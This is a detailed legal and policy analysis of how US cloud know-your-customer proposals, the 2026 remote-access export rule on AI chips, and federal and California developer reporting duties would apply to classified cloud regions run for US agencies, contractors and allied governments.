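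There is a strong case that a US agency counts as a US person under the proposed rule. An agency is an organization in the ordinary sense of the word. Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, so the CIA easily fits the definition's phrase about entities organized under US law. The phrase fits the National Security Agency a little less naturally, because President Truman created it by secret memorandum in 1952, but the agency has its headquarters in Maryland and would qualify as a person located in the United States.

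One legal argument against this reading is that American courts presume the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless the context shows otherwise. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), when it held that the Postal Service could not use a patent procedure open to any "person". A court might or might not apply the presumption to the proposal, which is a draft regulation with its own definitions.

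The argument would not bring an agency under the rule, however. A customer is "any individual or entity" that contracts with a provider, and a person is also an individual or entity. If an agency is an entity, it is both a customer and a person, and its location and legal origin make it a US person. If it is not an entity, it is neither a customer nor a foreign person. An agency would fall under the rule only if it were an entity neither organized under US law nor located in the United States, and no American intelligence agency fits that description.

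The limit to foreign persons has a legal reason as well as a policy one. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president, after declaring a national emergency, to regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Commerce could not easily use the same law to demand reports about an American agency's dealings with an American company. It would probably need a new statute or a different source of authority to cover domestic customers.

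### Three customers in a classified region

The rule's effect would depend on who owns the customer, so it would differ for an agency, an American-owned contractor and a contractor with a large foreign owner.

| Customer | Foreign beneficial owner? | Foreign-customer checks and records | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | No | No | No |
| Contractor with only US owners | No | No | No |
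| Contractor, 30% held by a foreign citizen living abroad | Yes | Yes | Only if the run is for the owner; the text is ambiguous |
| Contractor, 30% held by a foreign citizen living in the US | No | No | No |
| Contractor, 30% held by a foreign company in which nobody has a large stake | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear if the run is for the foreign company |

Suppose an intelligence agency rents 32,000 chips in a Top Secret region and trains a model using 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider already knows its customer from the contract. Nobody owns 25 percent of an agency, and the officials who exercise substantial control over it are Americans. The provider would record that the customer is a US person and have no further duties toward the account. Commerce would learn nothing about the training run. At most, the agency might be counted in the total number of customers on the provider's annual certification,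 though that total might leave out classified accounts.

A provider would have to do slightly more work for a contractor in a Secret region, using reasonable diligence to check the claim that the company and its beneficial owners are American. After that check, the rule would no longer apply to the account, whether or not the contractor is training a model for an agency, because the rule depends on who holds the account.

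According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a contractor would later lose the exception for American customers if its account gained a foreign beneficial owner or if it resold part of the account to a foreign person. Customer Identification Programs would need procedures that require customers to report new beneficial owners. Section 7.302(d) is awkwardly drafted because it frees an American account from every other provision of the subpart, which would seem to include this reporting duty. The bureau plainly meant accounts that lose the exception to come back under the rule.

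Suppose a French citizen living in Paris owns 30 percent of a cleared American contractor. The contractor is a US person because it is an American company, but one of its beneficial owners is not, so the exception does not apply. The provider would have to identify the owner, verify his identity, and keep the records. If he moved to Virginia, he would count as a US person because he would be located in the United States, and the exception would apply.

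A beneficial owner has to be an individual, so if a foreign company holds the 30 percent stake in the contractor, the provider has to look for a person behind that company. Someone who owns 60 percent of the company has an economic share of only 18 percent in the contractor (0.6 × 0.3), but she would probably count because she controls the whole 30 percent stake. If the company has thousands of small shareholders, perhaps nobody would count except an executive with substantial influence over the contractor itself.

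It is less clear whether the provider would have to report the foreign-owned contractor's training run. The contractor is a US person, so the transaction is not "by" a foreign person, and a model for the Pentagon is not really "for" the shareholder in Paris. On this reading, the provider would check the owner's identity but would not have to report the run. However, the report form requires the name of the foreign customer "or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that the drafters also expected reports about foreign-owned American companies. Commerce would have needed to settle this in a final rule.

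### Existing checks on foreign ownership

The government already examines the owners of cleared contractors much more closely than the proposal would. A company that wants a facility clearance, which allows it to hold classified contracts, must disclose its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The form covers foreign holdings of 5 percent or more of any class of the company's shares, while the proposal's threshold is 25 percent. It also covers foreign directors, debts to foreigners, contracts with them, and the share of revenue that comes from abroad. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews the answers for most defense contractors, and it also approves customers of Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors.

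A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to influence it in ways that could expose classified information or harm its classified work, even if that power has never been used. Such a company cannot hold a facility clearance until it agrees to protective measures.

The measures depend on how much power the foreign owner has. For a minority shareholder with no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution may be enough. If the shareholder has a seat, the usual measure is a security control agreement, under which cleared American directors with no ties to the owner oversee the protection of classified information. A foreign parent company can also transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens through a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The parent would keep its ownership interest under either arrangement, so the cloud proposal might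 still treat an individual behind it as a foreign beneficial owner, even though the Pentagon had already blocked that person's influence.

The identity checks would therefore add little in a classified region. The government would already know about the shareholder in Paris, and would have known at a 5 percent stake. The proposal could add information about the training run, because the ownership review covers access to secrets and does not produce a report of how many operations a contractor used to train a model. Even then, whether the government received that information would depend on the ambiguous phrase about beneficial owners, and it would receive it for a contractor with a French investor but not for an identical contractor without one.

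### Objections to the proposal

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected that the proposal conflicts with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law generally bars companies that offer communications or remote computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless another exception in the statute applies. This objection applies most strongly to the training reports, because providers would send Commerce a customer's name, payment details and login addresses without any such process.

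The identity records are easier to defend than the training reports. They would stay with the provider, and the proposal permits outside access only where it is lawful or consistent with the rule. One stated purpose is to make it easier to answer law enforcement requests, which would still have to follow the usual procedures. For the training reports, the government could point to the 1977 emergency law, which authorizes it to require records and reports about covered transactions. A court might still give priority to the 1986 privacy act, which is later and more specific. In response to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law, the Bureau of Industry and Security said only that the information was either unprotected or fell under an exception. It has not published a final rule, where it could address the 1986 act directly.

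The privacy objection is probably weak for a classified region. The ban on voluntary disclosure applies to services offered to the public, and a Top Secret region is open only to approved customers. If agencies and contractors resisted disclosure, the more likely reason would be that the information is classified.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that the definition of IaaS lacks "a coherent and rational scope". It also said Commerce had given providers too little guidance on what an acceptable "risk-based" identification program would contain, and urged the department to gather more evidence before adopting any requirements. The bureau's answer on scope is that the 2021 order had already fixed the definition, and that a narrow one would leave out services that hackers use. It chose loose standards for identification programs so that each provider could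 fit its program to its own products and customers. That aim is reasonable, but loose standards give a small provider little way of knowing whether its program is good enough before Commerce inspects it.

An earlier consultation, in 2021, drew 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed cost expected it to be substantial, and some warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies in other countries. Others doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers can get around them. The bureau accepted that compliance would cost money and offered flexible programs and exemptions in response. Some commenters opposed the exemptions, saying they would weaken the rule. These disputes concern commercial clouds with many anonymous customers, where a stolen credit card may be enough to open an account. In a classified region, the provider knows every customer, so the checks would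 cost little and bring little benefit.

### Where the proposal stands

Commerce published the proposal on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. It expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule but has not issued one. The entry *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* in the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the proposal's status as "processing consultation" and shows no step after the comment period closed.

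The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026, offers little sign of progress on the proposal, though its full entries are in a separate government database. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the proposal as due within a year, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The closest entry is a long-term plan for a rule on risks from certain data center transactions. The firm selected rules that affect international trade, so the omission is only weak evidence that Commerce has dropped the proposal. On the available evidence, the proposal is neither final nor formally withdrawn.

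The remote-access rule of November 2026 has not replaced the proposed know-your-customer rule. The National Law Review lists the remote-access rule under a different rulemaking number, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes that rule's customer checks as the responsibility of chip suppliers and foreign data centers.

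The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but left in place his own 2021 order, which still supports the identity checks on foreign customers. The training reports and the requirements for foreign resellers came from the revoked order. Commerce might try to base them on the 2021 order, which gives it broad powers to act against foreign hackers, but that order does not mention AI. If Commerce revived only the part with a clear legal basis, the contractor with a shareholder in Paris would go through identity checks, but no provider would have to report training runs.

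## What changes when the customer is a foreign government?

The 2024 proposal covers only foreign customers, so it would apply to an allied ministry but not to an American agency. On a plain reading, an American company that rents a secret cloud to an allied intelligence service would have to identify that service and report any qualifying training run to the Commerce Department. The remote-access rule, which unlike the proposal is in force, targets companies from China and other embargoed countries that rent American chips abroad. It can still affect an ally's classified facility, because suppliers of AI chips must now ask foreign data centers about their customers, and the operator of a classified facility may refuse to answer.

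### Isolated clouds for allied governments

In July 2024 the Australian government announced that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for it, in a partnership worth at least A$2 billion. An Australian subsidiary of Amazon is to run three data centers at undisclosed sites in Australia for the country's intelligence agencies and military. The press reported at the time that the cloud was expected to start in 2027.

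Britain's arrangement is older and less public. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ had bought a high-security cloud from Amazon for itself, MI5 and MI6. The newspaper's sources said the data would stay in Britain and Amazon would have no access to it. The agencies have not published the contract, so it is not publicly known how Amazon's staff and their own divide the work.

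Google's allied customers mostly buy its air-gapped product, which they can install in their own buildings. BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems, chose it in May 2025. BWI planned two separate installations in its own data centers and runs them itself. NATO's communications agency signed a contract for the same product in November 2025, to support an analysis and training center in Poland. The agency, or a contractor it appoints, would normally run that installation. Britain's Ministry of Defence also gave Google a £400 million cloud contract in September 2025.

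Oracle announced in March 2025 that Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, which buys and builds technology for the country's armed forces, would use an isolated Oracle cloud region with no connection to the internet. Neither side has published the contract. It is unclear which of them owns the hardware, and ownership matters under the remote-access rule.

### How the 2024 proposal would treat a ministry

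The proposal defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US person. Australia's defense department is not organized under US law and has its headquarters in Canberra, so it is a foreign person as long as it is a "person". A company might argue that a sovereign state is not one. American courts have been fairly willing to treat foreign governments as persons when a statute's purpose allows it. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the Supreme Court let foreign governments sue under an antitrust law open to any injured "person". If a court accepted the company's argument, the department would be neither a foreign person nor a customer, and the proposal would not apply to its account.

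The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, so an account that Australian defense staff opened from their embassy in Washington might escape the rule, while the same account opened from Canberra would be covered. Commerce probably did not intend this, and a provider that relied on it would be taking a risk, because the ministry behind the account would still be abroad.

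The proposal does not exempt allied governments. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a type of account from the identity checks, which would be a sensible way to treat an ally's intelligence service, but the training reports would still be required. The definition of malicious activity excludes hacking that US law authorizes, but this gives less help to an ally such as Australia, whose signals agency acts under Australian law. A model that could help that agency break into a foreign network could also help someone else do so, which is enough to make the model reportable.

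Whether anyone has to file the report depends on who runs the region, because the duties fall on US persons that offer the service. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) notes that the proposal does not apply on its face to providers outside the United States. If Amazon itself rented the region to Australia, it would have to report, but a subsidiary organized under Australian law is not a US person.

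The subsidiary might instead be a foreign reseller, a foreign company that obtains cloud service from an American provider and passes it on. It would then have to report to Amazon, and Amazon would have to report to Commerce. As Ankura explains, the American provider is accountable for its resellers' identity checks, and must investigate failures and in some cases end the relationship. Amazon could therefore be required to cut off its own subsidiary for obeying Australian secrecy law. If the subsidiary owns the hardware and runs the region without buying any service from its parent, it may be neither a provider nor a reseller under the proposal, in which case no report would be due.

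In the German case, BWI operates the machines, so no third party rents hardware to it. The arrangement therefore falls outside the proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service, just as an American agency's installation would. As a result, the proposal could cover an ally that rents a region from an American company but not a neighboring ally that runs the same kind of software on the same chips.

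### What a training report would give away

Suppose GCHQ rented 32,000 H100-class chips from Amazon in a region that Amazon ran directly, and used them for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Amazon would not have to report the run until Commerce published its definition of a large model, which a run of that size would almost certainly meet. Amazon would then have 15 days to file a report covering, among other things, the operation count, the dates, the model of the main chip and GCHQ's security practices.

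Several of these fields look harmless separately but reveal sensitive information when combined. A reader of the report could use the operation count, the dates and the chip model to estimate the number of chips and their power draw, about 45 megawatts. That would indicate the size of a secret facility and perhaps help narrow down its location, since there may be only a few sites in Britain with a secure building and that much power. The description of how the agency protects its weights, together with a list of past security failures, would be more obviously useful to a spy.

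Amazon would have to weigh the report against its duties to its customer. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a government contractor commits an offense by making a damaging disclosure about security or intelligence without lawful authority. Outside Britain the Act applies mainly to British citizens and Crown servants, so an executive in Seattle would probably worry more about the contract than about prosecution. Under the American proposal, failing to report could bring civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, or A$4 billion for a contract the size of Australia's. However, Commerce might count only the part of the contract connected with the training run.

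The conflict would be easy to resolve if the ally agreed to the report, since a disclosure that the British government authorizes is lawful. Britain and Australia already share a lot of intelligence with the United States, and either might routinely tell the National Security Agency about a large training run. But an ally might object to sending the same facts to a trade regulator through a process with no channel for classified information. It could then insist on running the hardware itself, as Germany does, or buy from a non-American company, and the proposal would no longer provide information about that customer.

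### Whether the provider would have "knowledge"

A provider has to report a run only if it has "knowledge" of it, which includes awareness that a run is highly probable. An isolated region can keep the provider from seeing the customer's code and data, but a company whose own staff operate the region would still notice tens of thousands of linked chips working together for three months. Microsoft likewise relied on its own business records, without looking at the customer's content, when it reviewed its services to an Israeli military customer in 2025.

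The test also requires that the model could help in cyberattacks, and a large training run doesn't by itself show that it could. A provider could reasonably say that it doesn't know whether an allied agency is training a model to translate intercepted messages or to find flaws in software. Commerce could reply that any general-purpose model of that size would have some ability to find flaws. The phrase "results or could result" favors Commerce, because it refers to the model that the transaction makes possible, and a provider can know what is possible without seeing the code.

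If a provider asked its customer for a clause forbidding inspection so that it would have nothing to report, Commerce could call that willful blindness and treat the provider as having known. But an allied intelligence service demands such clauses for its own reasons, and every bidder has to accept them, so it would be hard to show that the provider was avoiding knowledge. It would be harder still if only a subsidiary's locally cleared employees could see the load on the machines and they were not allowed to describe it to the American parent. Courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but here the employer is the subsidiary, not the parent.

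### The remote-access rule, step by step

The Commerce Department released the remote-access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security will administer. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

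Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

The rule's main provision is a new section of the export regulations, §744.24. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the export regulations' list of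 countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as some countries whose governments cooperate with the American military, such as Iraq. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also names Cambodia, but BIS (2026) removed that country from the group in a separate rule earlier in the year.

Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

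989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold works out to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, drawing roughly one megawatt. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would complete about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or 2.4 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a company export more than twice as much without a license under its allowance for low-volume orders.

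An operator cannot keep a data center below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network "as a unified whole", even if the link is purely digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators of several sites to consider whether to keep the machines that serve customers from embargoed countries separate from their other machines.

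A listed company does not avoid the rule by renting through a middleman either. The rule covers access "to or for" a listed company, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the bureau reads "for" to include a customer from elsewhere that trains models for such a company, helps train them, or supplies it with models. Any data center can count rented chips from its billing records, but finding out for whom a customer is training a model takes much more knowledge of the customer's business.

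Under a note to the rule, suppliers must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the foreign data center's customer checks. Those checks should establish whether people or companies from Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Otherwise, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

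The duty continues after delivery. Commerce treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the hardware, which requires authorization even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient of this. Data centers that provided a "significant" volume of computing power to listed companies before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but it is reasonable to expect the 12,000,000 figure to apply.

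The rule's one exemption lets a data center provide computing power to a listed company for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products on a shopping site, if the supplier reports the arrangement to Commerce. It does not cover any system that generates text, images or other new content. Katten warns that the exemption appears to conflict with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license.

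### A classified facility that will not name its users

A supplier that wants to ship 4,000 AI chips to Australia's Top Secret cloud needs no license if it can show that it had no reason to suspect a prohibited use. The customers are Australian agencies, and none is a company headquartered in China or Russia, so the use is permitted whatever the agencies train. The 12,000,000 threshold does not limit Australia's own computing because it counts only access by listed companies.

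To show this, the supplier has to ask the facility's operator about its customer checks. The operator may answer that its customer list is secret. Read literally, that is a refusal to provide information, and it would put the supplier on notice that its chips might be going to a prohibited user. A&O Shearman says that the supplier must resolve a red flag before proceeding, while Holland & Knight and Katten stress that the supplier would be presumed to have knowledge. Jones Day and Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) give both steps and agree that the presumption does not apply if the supplier resolves the red flag first.

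An operator could probably do that without naming any users. The rule calls for information about the checks the data center performs and whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls a customer. The operator could state that every user is a government agency or a contractor with a security clearance, and that Australian security officials have examined each contractor's ownership. That statement would be true, and it would be better evidence than most commercial data centers could offer. The bureau decides what counts as "sufficient", and it has not said whether an allied government's written assurance is enough.

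The customer checks could still cause trouble. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the note on customer checks covers any direct or indirect ownership or control. An Australian contractor whose shareholders include a Chinese fund with a small stake would not trigger the license requirement, since its ultimate parent is Australian. An honest answer to the supplier's question would still have to mention the fund, and might reveal which contractor works in the facility.

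Much depends on the supplier. When Amazon ships chips to a region that its own subsidiary runs, the information can stay within one corporate group, though cleared staff in Australia may be unable to pass details to the export compliance office in the United States. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centers that American companies operate. For Google's air-gapped product in Germany, the American supplier would have to ask the operator of the armed forces' computers directly and rely on the answer.

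None of the exclusions the law firms describe depends on the customer being an allied government. American export regulations have a long-standing license exception for agencies of cooperating governments, which covers most of NATO, but as National Law Review explains, §744.24 does not permit license exceptions unless the bureau provides otherwise. The omission makes more sense given the rule's purpose, since an allied agency using its own computers needs no license under the section and therefore no exception. The gap is in the rules on what evidence suppliers must collect, which the drafters seem to have written with commercial data centers in mind.

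A supplier that could not resolve its doubts would have to apply for a license. The bureau would decide case by case, and the Defense, State and Energy departments normally take part in such reviews. Some of their officials could discuss an ally's secret program with the ally, so a license application is a better channel for classified information than anything in the 2024 proposal, though it is a slow way to approve a routine delivery.

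### Singapore and the new destination licenses

The rule also now requires a license for shipments of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the shipment's purpose. Commerce considers chips in these five countries likely to be diverted to prohibited users. The requirement is directly relevant to an allied military cloud because Singapore's defense agency uses an Oracle region.

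American companies are excluded from the license requirement. The exclusion applies if the final recipient or user (the "ultimate consignee or end user") is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. In return, the supplier must send Commerce a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, "any additional end users", and the product, quantity, total processing performance and date of each transaction.

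If Oracle buys and owns the chips in Singapore's region, it is the ultimate consignee and the exclusion should apply. The supplier's report would then probably have to name the defense agency as an additional end user. If the agency buys the chips itself, neither the recipient nor the user is American, so the supplier needs a license. In *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (Legal 500, 2026), the firm Torres Trade Law writes that a Singapore address is only the beginning of the analysis.

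| New shipment of AI chips | License because of the destination? | What Commerce would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Germany or Poland | No | Nothing routinely; the supplier keeps evidence of customer checks |
| Singapore, with Oracle as final recipient | No, if the supplier reports | A monthly report with users, chip type and quantity |
| Singapore, with the defense agency as buyer | Yes, decided case by case | A license application |
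| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved entities take part | A license application, with approval presumed |

In either case, Commerce would therefore learn how many new chips went into Singapore's isolated region and could calculate how large a training run they might support, but it would learn nothing about the runs. The reports would omit chips in place before November 19 unless somebody moved or transferred them. Commerce would get no such count for the Australian and German facilities, because those countries are not on the list.

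Among friendly states, the United Arab Emirates comes closest to having special treatment. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, and A&O Shearman links the country's position to a separate rule of July 2026 that names it for favorable treatment. Commerce has shown that it will make such provisions for a partner it wants to supply, and it could write a similar one for allied defense and intelligence agencies. Allies and their suppliers can ask for one during the comment period.

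### Does Commerce have the authority?

The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer sends none of these to the customer. The bureau took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009, and Legal 500 reports that it reaffirmed the position in 2014. Cloud companies relied on that advice for more than a decade.

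Commerce responds that the rule controls chips according to their end use, as export rules have long done for weapons programs and military customers. The regulations already count a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer, so on this view a data center that starts renting to a Chinese company has transferred its chips. The Vanguard USA, quoting the rule through TechCrunch, reports that Commerce considers the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

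This argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier is exporting something and can find out in advance where it is going. It is weaker for a foreign data center that bought its chips lawfully and already rents them to Chinese customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires such data centers to get a license within 90 days but does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. The firm also argues that the bureau's earlier support for a bill to extend its authority to remote access suggests it thought it needed one.

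Commerce also claims that part of the restriction is old. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that guidance of May 31, 2026, said this still applied to subsidiaries operating elsewhere. The November rule now states that the older control always covered shipments to a data center where such a company was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of the computing power. It adds that companies that read the control more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review article on the rule mocks Commerce's claim that a ban nobody had noticed had existed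 for three years. Commerce's wording does support a broad reading of "for", but the bureau's own published advice on cloud services supported a narrower one.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle the matter. Lawler (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, later proposed adding it to a larger House bill. WilmerHale reported on November 18 that the act had not become law. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

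Lawler's amendment is broader than the November rule. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item "through a network connection", whether purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The definition does not mention embargoed countries. An Australian analyst who logs in to a Top Secret region over a private government network is a foreign person using American chips through a network connection, so the Act would let Commerce regulate allied classified clouds directly. It would not require Commerce to do so, and the bill's supporters were concerned with "foreign adversaries".

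A company would have difficulty challenging the rule in court because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. It could mainly argue that the rule is unconstitutional or that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute. A successful challenge would probably remove the requirements for data centers that only rent out chips they already own. Licenses for new hardware would remain in place, so suppliers would still have to ask a foreign facility, classified or not, who its customers are.

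## Do reporting duties on AI developers cover training in a classified region?

No current American law requires a developer to tell the federal government that it is training a large model, in a classified region or anywhere else. The Commerce Department demanded this information from companies in January 2024, under an executive order that had no exception for classified work, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law deals mainly with models that companies release or use themselves, and no state can impose its law on a federal agency.

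### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of President Biden's October 2023 order dealt with developers separately from cloud providers' foreign customers. It told Commerce to require reports from "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

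Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and who owned the weights. They also had to give the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Commerce would have learned much more from these reports than from the cloud providers' reports, which had no field for dangerous abilities.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. About 32 H100-class chips could perform that many operations in 90 days, so a government biodefense laboratory could cross the threshold with four ordinary AI servers. But the laboratory would have had no duty to report the model, because the order required only companies to report on models.

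The order's wording was broader for hardware. "Companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" had to report any very large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. That wording could cover an intelligence agency, which is an organization in everyday English, but the drafters may have meant to add only universities and nonprofit groups.

The duty to report hardware also applied to cloud companies, whoever their customers were. A provider with a large enough cluster in a Top Secret region would have had to tell Commerce where it was. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips drawing some 140 megawatts. The order used the same threshold for foreign customers' training runs. As with those runs, an agency could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster too small to report.

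### Commerce's September 2024 proposal

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developers. In September it proposed requiring regular reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). This proposal is separate from the January 2024 proposal on cloud providers.

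A "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a cluster with peak performance above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would then have sent questions, and recipients would have had 30 days to answer. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

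The September proposal defines a covered US person in almost the same way as the cloud proposal defines a US person. Being a US person keeps an American agency outside the cloud proposal but would bring it under the September proposal. The September proposal contains no exclusion for federal agencies or classified work, so on a literal reading the CIA would have had to notify Commerce of a large training run.

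That reading is probably wrong, because a regulation cannot require reports from anyone its underlying statute does not cover. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports from "any person" to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The U.S. Code defines "person" here to include individuals, companies, "any other organized group of persons" and "any State or local government or agency thereof", but does not list the federal government. Courts also presume that "person" excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail*.

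The word "includes" leaves some room for the other view, since it usually introduces a list of examples. But the bureau's explanation refers throughout to companies, and the Institute for Law & AI described the proposal as a duty on "any U.S. company" planning a large enough run. The president would not need this regulation to learn about an agency's training run, because he can order the agency to report it.

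Contractors are a much clearer case. A company that trained a model for the Pentagon in a Secret region would have been a covered US person, as would a private organization that runs a nuclear weapons laboratory under contract. The secrecy of the work would not have exempted either from reporting.

The proposal did not explain how developers should report training in a classified region. They were to notify the bureau by ordinary email, which is not permitted for classified information. The bureau could have prescribed a more secure method for the detailed answers, and it asked for comments on how to collect and store them. It also promised the confidentiality that the Defense Production Act gives to business information, but that does not authorize a contractor to disclose classified information to an official who lacks the right clearance. Commerce would have needed a classified channel,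 or an agreement with the Defense Department, before it could enforce the duty in a classified region.

The proposal counted fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to each run separately, so the operations used to train the original model would not have been included. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example, on ten billion tokens, takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

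Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the September proposal since President Trump revoked the order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as not finalized, but that entry relies on a copy from November 2024 and may be out of date. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a president could order similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the Act.

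### Voluntary federal arrangements

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for national security oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order requires neither licensing nor government clearance before a release. A developer that declines to take part in a voluntary arrangement does not violate a reporting duty.

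On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which run most of the known classified regions, did not sign it.

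An auditor appointed under the accord might still come across classified work at a company that signed, such as OpenAI or Google. To examine it, the auditor would need a clearance and the customer agency's permission, neither of which the company can give.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foundation model must be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The law would not cover a model that an agency or contractor trains only to find ships in satellite images, however large it was.

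The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

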